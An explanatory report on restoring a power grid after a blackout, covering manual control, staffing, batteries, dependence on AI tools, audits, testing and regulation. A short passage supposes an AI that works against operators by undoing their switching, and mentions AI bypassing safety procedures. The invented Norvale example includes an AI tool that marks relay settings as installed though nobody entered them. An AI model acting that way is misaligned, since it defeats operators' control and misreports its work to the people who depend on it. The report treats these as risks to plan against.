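False information can be worse than none. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, gave the example of a display that shows a dead substation as live, so nobody goes to restore it. One answer is to measure the voltage separately. The research arm of the US rural electric cooperatives brought a device that did this and compared the readings with the commands passing through the control network.

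If a breaker has moved without an order, a technician can go to the substation, set the breaker to local control and operate it by hand. Most breakers ignore remote commands while under local control, according to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020). The article, by the cooperatives' chief scientist, also describes a device that uses machine learning to detect unusual traffic, and reports that the device had shown the true state of the grid in every exercise up to then. A technician with a voltmeter can check whether a line is live without machine learning, but only at one substation at a time.

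In the last exercise, utility volunteers and National Guard members operated the new tools rather than the researchers, which makes the result more relevant to a real emergency. But Plum Island is only three miles long, so crews never had to cross a region with the traffic lights out. DARPA was also testing new tools, not measuring how long a manual restoration takes.

DARPA also says that without SCADA or EMS, engineers can spend weeks building models of the network by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a prototype program that builds them in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Organisations that save models of each restoration step, as some in the FERC study did, would have much less modelling to do.

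### Finding enough people

Suppose a company has to watch 30 substations around the clock, with two people at each per 12-hour shift. It needs 30 × 2 × 2 = 120 people, not counting drivers, relief staff and extra operators.

One organisation in the FERC study had a plan that needed fewer people. It would keep skilled staff at certain base substations around the clock and send crews from there to inspect others along fixed routes. With ten base substations and five two-person crews, each covering four of the other 20 substations, the same company would need 40 people for the base substations and 20 for the crews, or 60 in total. The control room would get readings from the 20 substations without permanent staff only when a crew visited.

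All eight organisations believed they had enough people. To stretch their skilled staff, some would move them on once the switching at a substation was finished and leave someone else to read the meters. Line and construction crews can take these readings after some training, and one organisation had made videos of particular substations for people who didn't normally work there.

Crews may find it harder to reach substations. Most of the eight utilities expected traffic delays, and one had arranged for helicopters. Few substations have food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may not have power.

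Some substations once had resident staff. E&E News reported on an argument for simpler controls by Michael Assante and two colleagues, who recalled a man named Fred who slept at his substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. They suggested that the most important sites might need a few people like him again. Marty Edwards, then head of the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, cautioned that manual control is much harder for a company whose equipment is spread across several states.

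### Batteries and telephones

Substation batteries usually last eight hours, which may be too short, because all eight organisations in the FERC study thought a full restoration could take more than a day, even with SCADA. Crews can extend battery life by switching off unneeded equipment, but only once they reach the substation. If a crew arrives after three hours and cuts the drain by a third, the remaining five hours become seven and a half, for a total of ten and a half.

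In Chile, an eight-hour battery would not have lasted long enough everywhere. The northern area of Iquique had no black start plant of its own, and its restoration plan could not begin until 06:23 the next morning, 15 hours after the blackout. The battery would have run out by about 23:15.

Some of the American organisations have permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths, and several have portable ones. Getting fuel to the generators can still be a problem. One participant pointed out that a fuel depot's pumps need electricity to fill the delivery trucks, and that the trucks may be parked behind electric garage doors.

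Telephones limit the pace of restoration even when they work. If one operator calls 30 substations and each call takes two minutes, a full round takes an hour. Cold load pickup typically fades faster than that, so most readings would be out of date before the round ended. Three operators could finish in 20 minutes. Operators have to concentrate on the few substations that affect the next step and let the others call if something goes wrong.

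The public networks may not be available. The eight organisations expected mobile networks to be overloaded, and those that relied on satellite phones worried about limited capacity and delays that make conversation awkward. Most wanted to own the systems they would depend on, and all those with field crews had their own backup radio or other wireless system. Several companies' voice systems failed in the Iberian blackout. FERC and its partners suggest agreeing in advance on the order in which to try each system, such as landline, then radio, then satellite.

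### Equipment without a manual mode

A crew at a substation can help only if the equipment there accepts local control. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes an effort by American utilities to ensure they can run the grid without its digital systems. Part of this effort is keeping the pistol-grip handles that staff use to open and close circuits at a substation. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, thinks the country must be careful not to lose them.

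Others see manual controls as a distraction. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by E&E News, called it "a step backward" to pursue them at the expense of better cyberdefences. His objection is reasonable if the money for them comes out of the security budget. But local switches are useful whether or not an attacker caused the failure, and better security would not have helped Transelec, whose control centre failed because of problems with batteries and a generator.

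Some newer equipment can't be switched by hand. The switches inside an inverter, for example, open and close thousands of times a second. For a grid-forming battery, manual operation means that staff on site can start it, set its voltage and frequency, and close its breaker from a local panel. If the panel needs a connection to the owner's control centre or the manufacturer's servers, a crew at the battery can't operate it when that connection is down.

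## Finding and removing dependence on AI

AI can create a hidden dependence, just as a battery panel does when it needs the manufacturer's servers. For example, operators may come to rely on a load forecast from a machine-learning model, or a contractor may use one to send out crews. To find these dependences, a grid company has to check what every step of the restoration needs.

### What grid companies use AI for

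AI does not run grids today. Utilities mostly use it for work before or around switching. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting load and weather, managing trees near lines, getting customers to use less at busy times (demand response), and coordinating small batteries and generators. Coordinating batteries and generators comes closest to control, because the software sends commands to equipment. In New York, Con Edison uses AI to look for failing equipment, and the state's power authority uses it to analyse drone pictures of vegetation. In Texas, ERCOT's machine-learning models only advise its operators.

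AI's uneven results, and the difficulty of checking them, have held back its wider use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Even so, AI is moving closer to the control room. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that would support operators in real time.

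On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence real or virtual environments, so a forecasting model counts even if it doesn't control any equipment. A restoration audit needs an equally broad definition, because a wrong forecast can lead an operator to connect too much load.

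### Restoration planners in research

Researchers have built AI systems that plan how to restore power and tested them on simulated networks. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes one made of five agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 language model.

At each step, ordinary software lists the possible actions (connecting a load, repairing a line, closing a tie switch or starting a local generator) and passes a shortlist to the agents. One agent suggests priorities, and another writes four to six plans of three to six actions each. The software then simulates every plan and checks that voltages stay within 5% of normal and no line is overloaded. A third agent picks a plan, the system carries out only the plan's first action, and the process repeats. The other two agents record what has worked and explain the choice.

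Chowdhury and Li compared this system with a tree search, a program that tries many sequences of actions and has no learned model. They tested each method on the same 25 outages on each of three standard test networks and scored it by the load it restored, weighted by priority.

| Test network | Steps allowed | Language-model agents | Tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes | 10 | 2.82 | 2.73 | 3% |
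| 33 nodes | 15 | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3% |
| 69 nodes | 10 | 3.20 | 3.01 | 6% |
| 69 nodes | 15 | 4.28 | 4.01 | 7% |
| 118 nodes | 10 | 3.23 | 2.47 | 31% |
| 118 nodes | 15 | 4.63 | 4.47 | 4% |

The agents scored highest in all six cases, but usually by a small margin. An operator left with the tree search but without the language model would lose 3 to 7% of the score in five of the six. Two reinforcement learning programs, trained by trial and error on 200 simulated outages, did worse than both the agents and the tree search alone.

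The test also left out much of what makes a black start hard. The software checks each step with a power flow calculation, which gives the steady voltages and currents after that step. It doesn't show how far the frequency dips when a load comes on, or whether transformer inrush trips the generator. The results are good evidence that language models can choose a sensible order for reconnecting a local network, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could restart a national one.

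Some versions of reinforcement learning need an accurate model of how the network behaves, which *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* notes is hard to get. Other versions don't need an explicit model, but they still need practice, and no operator will black out a real network hundreds of times to train them.

Some projects give the language model a smaller job. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a conventional optimisation program plans how to restore the grid's measurements after a disaster, and the language model explains the plan and answers operators' questions. Because general language models lack knowledge of grid physics, *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to imitate an optimisation program's switching decisions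 when a utility turns off lines for safety. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 46 cases for each of two grids, but their task is to fix a power flow calculation that has failed to reach a solution. That would help a planning engineer more than a control room in a blackout.

### What the rules cover

NERC's mandatory CIP security standards apply to the computers that control the North American grid and to the people with access to them. They don't fit AI well. CIP-010 requires utilities to record how these computers are set up and approve any change. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record. CIP-004 covers background checks and training for staff. A commentator on the industry website Energy Central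 objects to suggestions that AI agents could get access under this standard as if they were employees, arguing that nobody can definitively audit or repair a large language model.

NERC reviewed the standards in a roadmap published in January 2026. Its vice president of engineering, quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that grid operations are changing faster than the standards. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that operations increasingly depend on "low impact" systems, including those at smaller inverter-based plants. These systems face lighter requirements, so an audit that covers only the systems under the strictest rules could miss a battery the restoration plan depends on.

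The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk. The obligations for such systems, including logs and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Even then, the ability to stop an AI system will be of little use to an operator who can't finish the restoration without it.

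Security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, have also published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The risks it lists include models that drift away from the real process and AI that bypasses safety procedures. Either could leave a fault that nobody notices until the equipment has to work alone.

### Three conditions to plan for

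Operators might have to restore a grid under any of three conditions, each worse than the one before.

**AI is unavailable.** The model has lost its power supply or its data link, or the company has switched it off. Its past work is sound. People or fixed-logic automation have to do its remaining tasks, and the main drawback is delay.

**AI has left errors behind.** The model no longer runs, but some settings or records it left are still wrong. A relay may have a trip limit too narrow for a small island, or a diagram may show an open breaker as closed. Staff have to check the equipment against backup copies that the AI could not have changed.

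**AI is working against the operators.** The model still has access and sends commands that undo their work. It may be malfunctioning, an attacker may control it, or it may be pursuing a goal that conflicts with theirs. This is hypothetical for grids, though human attackers did something similar in Ukraine in 2015 when they opened breakers remotely. Staff first have to cut the model's access by switching equipment to local control, unplugging data links and cancelling passwords, then look for the errors it left.

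A plan that covers only the first condition may fail in the other two. A backup copy of the relay settings doesn't help if the AI can write to it.

### The audit

The chain is only as good as its weakest link, and there are many links. If each of ten had a 5% chance of containing a hidden dependence, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

| Link | Question to ask | Sign of hidden dependence | Remedy |
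|---|---|---|---|
| Unit start | Can station staff start the unit with every outside data link unplugged? | The start sequence waits for a remote permission | Local authority to start, and a start button that works offline |
| Inverter and governor control | What chose the droop and voltage settings, and can it change them? | Settings change without a work order | Fixed settings stored in the device, and a manual mode |
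| Protection settings | When did an engineer last compare the relay with a separate record? | The only record is in the software that proposes settings | Signed copies at the substation |
| Switching order | Could operators write the next ten steps themselves? | Nobody can explain the present order | A paper plan that includes the newest equipment |
| Load estimates | Where does each feeder's figure come from? | The figure exists only in a live forecast | Printed ranges by season and time of day |
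| Communications | Can the control room reach the substation without public networks? | A cloud service routes the calls or holds the numbers | Separate voice links and a printed directory |
| Fuel and crew logistics | Who sends out trucks and crews if the scheduling software stops? | Crews learn their jobs only from an app | Fuel on site, standing assignments and fixed meeting points |
| Site access | Can a crew open the gate and the relay room? | A central server approves each badge or face | Mechanical keys held by the crews |
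| Vendor cloud services | Does the equipment still work after a week offline? | A login or licence check needs the internet | Offline operation written into the contract |
| Staff knowledge | Who has done this task by hand, and when? | The same two names come up for every task | Retained staff, and time to teach others |

Engineers can start by asking staff, but staff may not know that a product they bought contains a learned model, so vendors have to answer too. Where possible, engineers should unplug a spare unit in a workshop and see what stops. They also have to look outside their own company, because a utility's list of AI tools won't include the gas supplier's dispatch software or the telephone company's network controls.

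A US executive order of 26 August 2026 prepares to block some foreign-made transformers, batteries, inverters and software from the bulk power system, and would let the Secretary of Energy set conditions on the use and updating of equipment already installed, according to Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency*. This could remove some vendors' remote access, but the audit is concerned with dependence, whatever the equipment's origin. An inverter made in the US by a trusted company still fails if it won't start without that company's servers.

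Many of the faults an audit finds will have nothing to do with AI, but they are still worth fixing. A flat battery or an ordinary licence server can stop a restoration just as effectively as a dependence on AI.

### The audit in one region

Norvale is an invented region with a 100 MVA hydro unit in the hills, a 300 MW gas plant near its only city, and a 30 MW grid-forming battery with 60 MWh of storage next to the gas plant. Its restoration plan uses the battery to start the gas plant, with the hydro unit as the alternative.

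The hydro unit passes because its governor follows fixed logic and staff start it from a local panel. The battery is a problem because a learned trading model decides how much charge it holds, and the black start reserve is only an instruction to that model. The gas plant needs 2% of its capacity, or 6 MW, to start, so a half-hour attempt uses 3 MWh and four attempts use 12 MWh. If the last 10% of the battery's charge is unusable, the battery should never fall below 18 MWh, or 30% of its capacity. Norvale's engineers set this minimum in the battery's own controller, where the trading model can't change it.

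The vendor also retunes the battery's droop remotely, and staff need an online login to use the local panel. The company has the vendor install an offline login and disable remote changes to the settings. When engineers read the relays on the line from the hydro unit, they find one whose limits don't match the record. An AI tool had proposed new settings and marked them as installed, but nobody had entered them.

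The paper switching plan was written before the battery was installed and covers only the hydro unit, so the company adds a version for the battery's soft start.

Load estimates come from a learned forecast. On a mild evening, it estimates 4 MW for each city feeder. With the average cold load pickup measured in Austria and Germany, a feeder would draw 6.5 MW when reconnected, so the operator could connect two at a time and stay within PJM's 15 MW limit for a hydro unit of this size. Without the forecast, the operator has only the winter peak of 6 MW, which becomes 9.8 MW at reconnection and allows one feeder at a time. Connecting the first 20 feeders then takes 20 steps instead of ten, which adds an hour and 40 minutes at ten minutes a step. Printed figures for mild evenings would recover most of the lost time, and so would an operator who noticed that the first few feeders were drawing less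 than expected.

Crews also depend on an app for their assignments and on a central server to open the substation gates, so the company gives each crew a standing destination and a set of keys. The gas plant's supplier delivers backup oil when its software predicts that the plant is running low, so the new contract requires a fixed minimum in the tank. The control room has its own radio, but the call signs are in an online directory. Only three of the 12 operators have ever picked up load by hand.

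Before these repairs, if AI had merely been unavailable, Norvale's staff could not have used the battery's panel, but the hydro unit could have started the gas plant. The main setback would have been slower load pickup. If AI had left errors behind, the mismatched relay might have tripped the line and shut down the hydro unit with it.

With AI working against the operators, the battery would have been dangerous. Suppose it was connected to the hydro unit's island and a command switched it from charging at 30 MW to discharging at 30 MW. With H at 3 seconds, the surplus of 60 MW would make the frequency rise at

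50 × 60 / (2 × 3 × 100) = 5 Hz per second,

and it would pass 52 Hz in 0.4 seconds. No operator can react that fast. Staff have to unplug the battery's data link before they close its breaker, or leave the breaker open and do without it.

### When the AI's data centre needs the grid

Dependence becomes circular if operators need an AI to restore the grid and the AI runs in a data centre that needs the grid. Backup generators postpone the problem. If the data centre has fuel for 24 hours and operators using the AI can restore its supply in ten, the circular dependence causes no trouble. But if two islands collapse during the restoration and it takes 30 hours, the AI stops six hours before supply returns. Operators would most want the AI's help in long, difficult restorations, which are also the most likely to outlast its fuel. They might have to finish without it, so even with backup generators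 they need a restoration path that doesn't use the AI.

A data centre is also hard to supply from a newly formed island. In the example from PJM's manual, an island with 800 MW of generation can take a sudden load of 130 MW at most. Operators would have to reconnect a 200 MW data centre in stages, and they would have to supply it before homes and perhaps hospitals.

Large computing loads can also disappear suddenly. NERC issued an alert in May 2026 after computing customers cut their demand or caused large oscillations within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent the federal regulator separate proposals on computing loads in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). If an 800 MW island on a 60 Hz system with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds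 lost 100 MW of load, its frequency would start to rise by nearly 1 Hz per second.

Using a model in a data centre outside the blackout keeps the model powered, but restoration still depends on communication links that need power too. Chowdhury and Li's agents call GPT-5.4 over the internet at every step. If a call fails, their software uses a fixed scoring formula instead, which removes this dependence as long as the software runs on a computer with its own power supply. A model kept in the control room needs only the control room's power, but Transelec's control room lost power in Chile.

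Planners can break the similar loop in Texas by giving the gas facilities their own power. When the loop involves AI, they have the easier option of making the AI unnecessary.

### The case for using AI

Operators can remove their dependence on AI and still use it. Refusing to use it can do harm, because people on ventilators and in unheated homes are waiting for power, and a plan that restores it an hour sooner helps them a lot.

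Restoration involves more choices than people can compare. Ten feeders can be restored in about 3.6 million orders. Experienced operators ignore nearly all of these, but they may also miss a good one. A grid with thousands of small batteries and solar farms has more devices than control room staff could contact by telephone. In 2024, a working group on AI in grid operation at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, concluded that AI could help with data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and the growing mental load on operators. ERCOT says that learned models let operators decide faster at critical moments.

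People also make mistakes. A planner that tracked every breaker might have caught the badly timed switching that kept tripping the Pilmaiquén plant in Chile.

These are good reasons to use software, but only some of them require AI. A fixed rule can block a switching order if a breaker is in the wrong position, much as a sync-check relay does. Britain's zone controller balances an island without machine learning. Even in choosing the restoration order, simulating the alternatives helps more than the language model does, on Chowdhury and Li's figures. AI probably has the greatest advantage with messy information, such as damage reports in ordinary language or the data behind forecasts for thousands of rooftop solar systems.

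### Advice that people can do without

One compromise is to let AI advise, or prepare plans in advance, provided that people can finish the restoration without it. Plans prepared in advance fit this condition well because operators can use printed copies if the AI is unavailable. An AI could search for better cranking paths all year, engineers could check the results with a separate simulation, and the company could print the plans it accepts. The simulation needs to be separate because an AI that checks its own plan may repeat its own error.

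Live advice is harder to do without. Suppose an AI guides a restoration of 90 steps and fails after step 40. If it chose an unusual order, the operators have a partly restored grid that no paper plan describes. They may not know why one feeder is off or how much reactive power the AI was reserving for the next line. Even a complete manual plan doesn't help much, because it starts from a dead grid.

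Operators can prepare for this by choosing checkpoints, which are grid states that also appear in the paper plan. The AI may propose any order of steps between two checkpoints but has to pass through each one. If checkpoints come every ten steps, operators are never more than nine steps from a state they have instructions for, and they can go back to the last one. Someone also has to keep the paper diagram up to date while the AI is working. This slows the work somewhat, and people in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

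Operators also have to be able to reject the AI's advice. An operator with no independent estimate of the next load can only accept the AI's figure or stop, so the AI is effectively in control even if its role is only to advise.

### Skills that nobody uses

The most serious objection to the compromise is that people will forget how to carry out even a good paper plan. Evidence from other professions supports this objection, with some qualifications.

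In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could still read their instruments and handle the aircraft quite well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

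If the same holds on a grid, operators will remember how to close a breaker long after they can no longer keep a mental picture of the whole island. An exercise that only has crews operate equipment by hand would then miss the skill most at risk.

A study of four Polish clinics suggests that doctors' skills can fade quickly after they start using AI (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The clinics had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without it, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the AI may explain part of the drop.

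Pilots and doctors do their jobs every day, but most grid operators never see a total blackout, so they have no daily practice in restoration for AI to take away. Most of the eight American organisations that FERC studied had never rehearsed a restoration without SCADA, and AI was not the cause. AI could still erode related skills that operators use daily, such as estimating load or judging how a line will affect the voltage.

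Skills are also lost when experienced operators leave. If a tenth of the operators leave each year and their replacements learn only with AI, the share who have ever worked without it falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, after five years and to 35% after ten. In a team of 12, that is about four people. Even if they remember everything, they might be too few to cover two shifts.

Some remedies fit into ordinary work. Operators can write down their own load estimate before they see the AI's, which keeps them in practice and reveals when the model has drifted. Companies can run certain shifts without the AI's advice while the grid is healthy and mistakes do little harm. They can also pay retired switching staff to stay on call and teach.

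## Testing the restoration path

Even well-practised operators need a restoration plan that works, and nobody can tell whether it does just by reading it. Regulators and company boards usually have to judge a plan without being able to carry it out, so the best evidence they can ask for is a record of tests. They also need to know how much each kind of test proves.

### The tests in order of strength

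Each test in the table covers more of the restoration than the one above it. The risk to customers generally grows too.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss | Risk to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Every step has a place, an order and a person | Records that don't match the equipment | None |
| Simulation | Voltage and frequency should stay within limits | Anything missing from the model, such as a flat battery | None |
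| Starting one unit | The unit can start on its own energy | Whether it can energise a line or carry load | Very small |
| Energising a dead line | The unit and relays can cope with line charging and inrush | Whether the next station will start | Small: the grid has one line fewer in reserve |
| Starting a second plant | The cranking path can do its job | Whether the plants can follow a changing load | Small: the grid does without both plants for a while |
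| Running an island on real load | Governors and staff can hold frequency and voltage | Cold load pickup after a long outage | Moderate: customers on the island may lose power |
| Full drill with control computers and AI off | People can complete the whole sequence themselves | Storm damage, or trouble in several regions at once | Moderate: much the same, but for longer |

A paper review is cheap and finds missing steps, as well as orders that two companies would read differently. The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the plan. Checking a sample of breakers and relay settings at the substations also helps, in case the equipment has changed since the plan was written.

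Simulation lets engineers try hundreds of cases, including ones too dangerous to attempt on real equipment. But the results are only as accurate as the model, which later tests can check. If the model predicts that a block of load will lower the frequency by 0.3 Hz and the real dip is 0.6 Hz, operators shouldn't rely on the model's other load limits until engineers have found the reason for the difference.

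Starting a unit while the station still draws power from the grid is weak evidence that it can start without the grid. *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* (Gest, 2025) reports that some US military bases ran their required monthly generator tests for only a few minutes and without fully disconnecting from the utility, so staff didn't know which equipment the generators would supply. Before testing a black start unit, the crew should open the breaker that feeds the station's auxiliary equipment, switch off the battery chargers and unplug outside data links.

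The company has to take a line out of service before it can test energising it, so the test has to wait for a season when the grid can spare the line. The test finds relays that stop a live source from connecting to a dead line, like the ones that caused problems at Cougar Dam. Starting a second plant is harder to arrange, because two owners have to give up production on the same day, but it is worth doing. In South Australia in 2016, the contracted station started but never gave Torrens Island a full supply, and a test of the whole cranking path would probably have revealed the faulty switching sequence.

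An island test can begin with load that no household depends on, such as the pumps at a hydro station, and add customers later. Suppose it supplies 2,000 customers, has a one in ten chance of failing, and staff need an hour to switch everyone back to the main grid. The expected loss is

2,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 200 customer-hours.

Such a test usually leaves customers without power for only minutes, so it doesn't reproduce cold load pickup. A feeder that draws 5 MW in the test might draw over 8 MW after a real blackout, and the assessor should ask whether the island had enough spare capacity to supply that.

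In the full drill, one team restores an isolated part of the grid using telephones, meters and paper. A second team keeps its screens and can stop the drill if something becomes dangerous, but gives no help. The organisers should cut the AI systems' network links, because people under pressure will look at a forecast they have promised to ignore. Besides missing AI, the organisers should plan for errors an AI has left behind and for hostile commands. To imitate the errors, they can put a few wrong entries in the diagrams and count how many the team finds before it closes a breaker. They should keep hostile commands to a separate test grid, such as the one DARPA used at Plum Island.

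### How much one pass proves

If a unit starts with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability pⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the unit starts more than nine times out of ten needs enough tests that

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which means 29 starts without a failure. At one test every three years, that would take more than 80 years. Pooling results from similar units helps, but it can hide a fault that only one of them has.

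The interval between tests also matters because a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If hidden faults develop at a rate of λ per year and tests are T years apart, the chance that a unit is out of order at a random moment is roughly λ × T / 2. With one such fault every ten years, that chance is 15% if the unit is tested every three years and 5% if it is tested yearly. A company can therefore do a simple isolated start every few months and the line and island tests, which are harder to arrange, every third year, although the simple starts won't find faults in the line's relays.

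### What the American and European rules require

NERC's *EOP-005-3* (2016) is the North American standard on restoration from black start units. The British Columbia version, published by WECC, the body responsible for reliability in western North America, requires transmission operators to verify their restoration plans at least every five years. They must show that the black start units can supply the real and reactive power the cranking paths need, and can pick up the first loads. They can do this by testing, simulation or analysis of real events, so an operator can comply without ever energising the path. The standard covers tests of the black start units separately.

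Operators must also have the approved plan in their main and backup control rooms, but an electronic copy is allowed, so a company could comply even if nobody can open the plan when the computers are down.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* sets the EU's rules for grid emergencies and restoration. Power stations that provide black start must test that capability at least every three years and repeat any test they fail. Grid operators must test the main and backup power supplies of their control rooms every year. Such a yearly test might have kept Transelec from losing its control centre in Chile. Article 41 also requires grid operators and black start providers to have voice links with at least 24 hours of backup power.

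These rules were already in place when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, and black start stations in both countries still failed. A station that passes a test by starting alone in quiet conditions can still fail when it has to supply an islanded part of the grid.

### The Iberian panel's recommendations

ENTSO-E's expert panel responded by recommending mandatory, realistic tests of black start and island operation every three years, according to Power Magazine. The tests would cover generators in different modes and with particular loads, such as hydro pumps or batteries. The existing regulation already sets a three-year interval, so the main changes are the realistic conditions and the testing of island operation. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that owners should repeat the test after any significant change to the voltage regulator or protection, even if three years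 haven't passed. That would catch a unit whose new relay settings suit the main grid but trip it on a small island.

The panel also recommends joint training at least every three years for transmission companies, distribution companies and important grid users. They would practise handing over the lead on frequency, controlling load pickup and synchronising islands. In all of these tasks, one company can undo another's work, as happened at Pilmaiquén in Chile, and companies can't learn to avoid that by training separately.

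The panel wants voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours without the public networks. Existing regulation requires 24 hours of voice. The recommendation adds measurements from the grid and independence from telephone companies, whose equipment may lose power. But Spain's transmission grid took more than 15 hours to restore with help from France and Morocco, so 24 hours leaves little margin if neighbouring countries can't help.

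All of this is voluntary. The panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows its advice, so regulators would have to turn it into rules.

### Britain's deadline

From 31 December 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days, according to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. The 60% target applies to each of the seven regions, so a quick recovery around London can't make up for a slow one in Scotland.

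To see what 24 hours demands, take a region with a target demand of 6,000 MW. It has to restore 3,600 MW. NESO wants the first block of customers connected within two and a half hours and is adopting an interval of ten minutes between blocks. That allows about 130 blocks in the first day, so they have to average

3,600 / 130 ≈ 28 MW.

The earliest blocks can be only about 10 MW, so later ones have to be larger. If each block takes 20 minutes, the average would be 55 MW. Running two islands at once halves the load each must pick up, which is one reason NESO wants companies to start at least two local plans per region in parallel.

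Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO relies on a model that simulates many possible restorations. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2025/26* (2024) gives average times of 33.7 hours to restore 60% of demand and 97 hours to restore all of it. The average for full restoration is within the 120-hour limit, but the average for 60% has to fall by almost 30%.

More recent evidence is better but incomplete. NESO says in its draft *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, open for comment until February 2026, that it will meet the deadline. Owners of 83% of contracted generating capacity had confirmed that by then they would have 72-hour resilience, the ability to stay ready through three days without outside power. In the previous framework, 202 of 443 companies connected to the grid, or 46%, met that requirement. The two percentages aren't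 comparable, because the first measures capacity under contract and the second counts companies of every size.

NESO had also completed 13 assessments of restoration providers, with four more scheduled. The most thorough test energised a 132 kV circuit, several busbars and two transformers, then restored supplies and synchronised another generator. This is strong evidence that one local plan works. Two other tests involved only units that synchronise with a live system, so they provide no evidence about restarting a dead one.

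Some of the work will finish after the 31 December deadline. New restoration services in the South West and Midlands will start in August 2027. A related change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for connected companies, will go to the regulator in late spring 2027, although NESO describes it in its consultation as not critical by the deadline. Britain may well have the required capability on 31 December, but the evidence for this comes from a model and from tests of separate parts.

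NESO is also introducing software that recommends restoration routes to its engineers. Its roadmap lists one blackout exercise that uses this tool and two others. Some exercises need to run without this software, whether or not any of it is AI. NESO says its exercises would be more valuable if they ran from end to end.

### What military bases found when they cut the power

US military bases test their backup power by cutting off the outside supply, which public grids avoid. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires each military department to hold these black start exercises on at least five bases a year through fiscal year 2032, for up to five days each. The outside supply has to stop before anyone turns on the backup generators, because an exercise that begins with the generators already running doesn't test whether they can start in an outage.

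Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, developed the exercises. Its staff have cut power to 33 bases for up to 15 hours, affecting more than 800,000 people, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. The Air Force's exercises last 12 hours and cover the whole base at a time of peak demand, and only those who need to know the date are told in advance, according to AFLCMC's *Air Force demonstrates defense-wide leadership through energy resilience readiness exercises*.

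Small equipment caused many of the failures. Batteries meant to supply power until a generator started were too old or ran down, and whole communications rooms shut off. Some generators failed because nobody had serviced or refuelled them. Others supplied only part of a building whose occupants thought all of it had backup power. Air conditioning was often missing from the emergency circuits, so computer rooms that still had power overheated and shut down. A paper review would probably not have predicted that, in one hangar, a pressure drop would coincide with a switch resetting and set off the fire-suppression system, filling the hangar with foam.

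*Resilience Results and Metrics* (2025), training material from the US Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), lists the most common problems from more than 30 exercises, including untested refuelling plans, fuel pumps without power, and backup sites that lacked electricity or staff. At some bases, operations depended on one person who knew how the infrastructure worked. Gest adds that drinking water can run out and sewage overflow soon after the power fails.

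Gest also reports that soldiers have to leave their posts when childcare centres close. The law lets planners exclude housing, shops and recreation facilities from an exercise, but losing a service that looks unimportant, such as childcare, can take people away from critical work. A utility that plans to put 60 people in its substations should ask who will look after their children.

The exercises still reveal faults. During one at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in April 2026, staff had to get a generator working again, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*.

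This is good evidence that disconnecting the power reveals dependences staff didn't know about, but weaker evidence about restoring a grid. That is because many of the generators supply a single building, nobody has to energise a long transmission line, and the live grid is still available at the site boundary. The planners also fix some problems on earlier visits, so a surprise outage would probably go worse.

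### Why no country tests a full restart

A national test would have to begin with a national blackout. If 20 million customers lost power for an average of 12 hours, the loss would be 240 million customer-hours, over a million times the expected loss from the island test above. Most of that loss would occur even if the restart went perfectly, and some people on medical equipment would probably die.

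Staff also couldn't call off a national test. When a small test fails, they reconnect the customers to a live grid, but a national test leaves no live grid inside the country. If the black start units then fail, as they did in Portugal, the test becomes a real disaster. Keeping power available from a neighbouring country would reduce this danger, but only if the tie-lines and the neighbour could carry the load.

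A successful test would also be less convincing than it sounds, because it would be a single trial under favourable conditions. Organisers would choose a mild day, fill the fuel tanks and have every crew waiting, so the result would be little guide to restoring power in a January storm.

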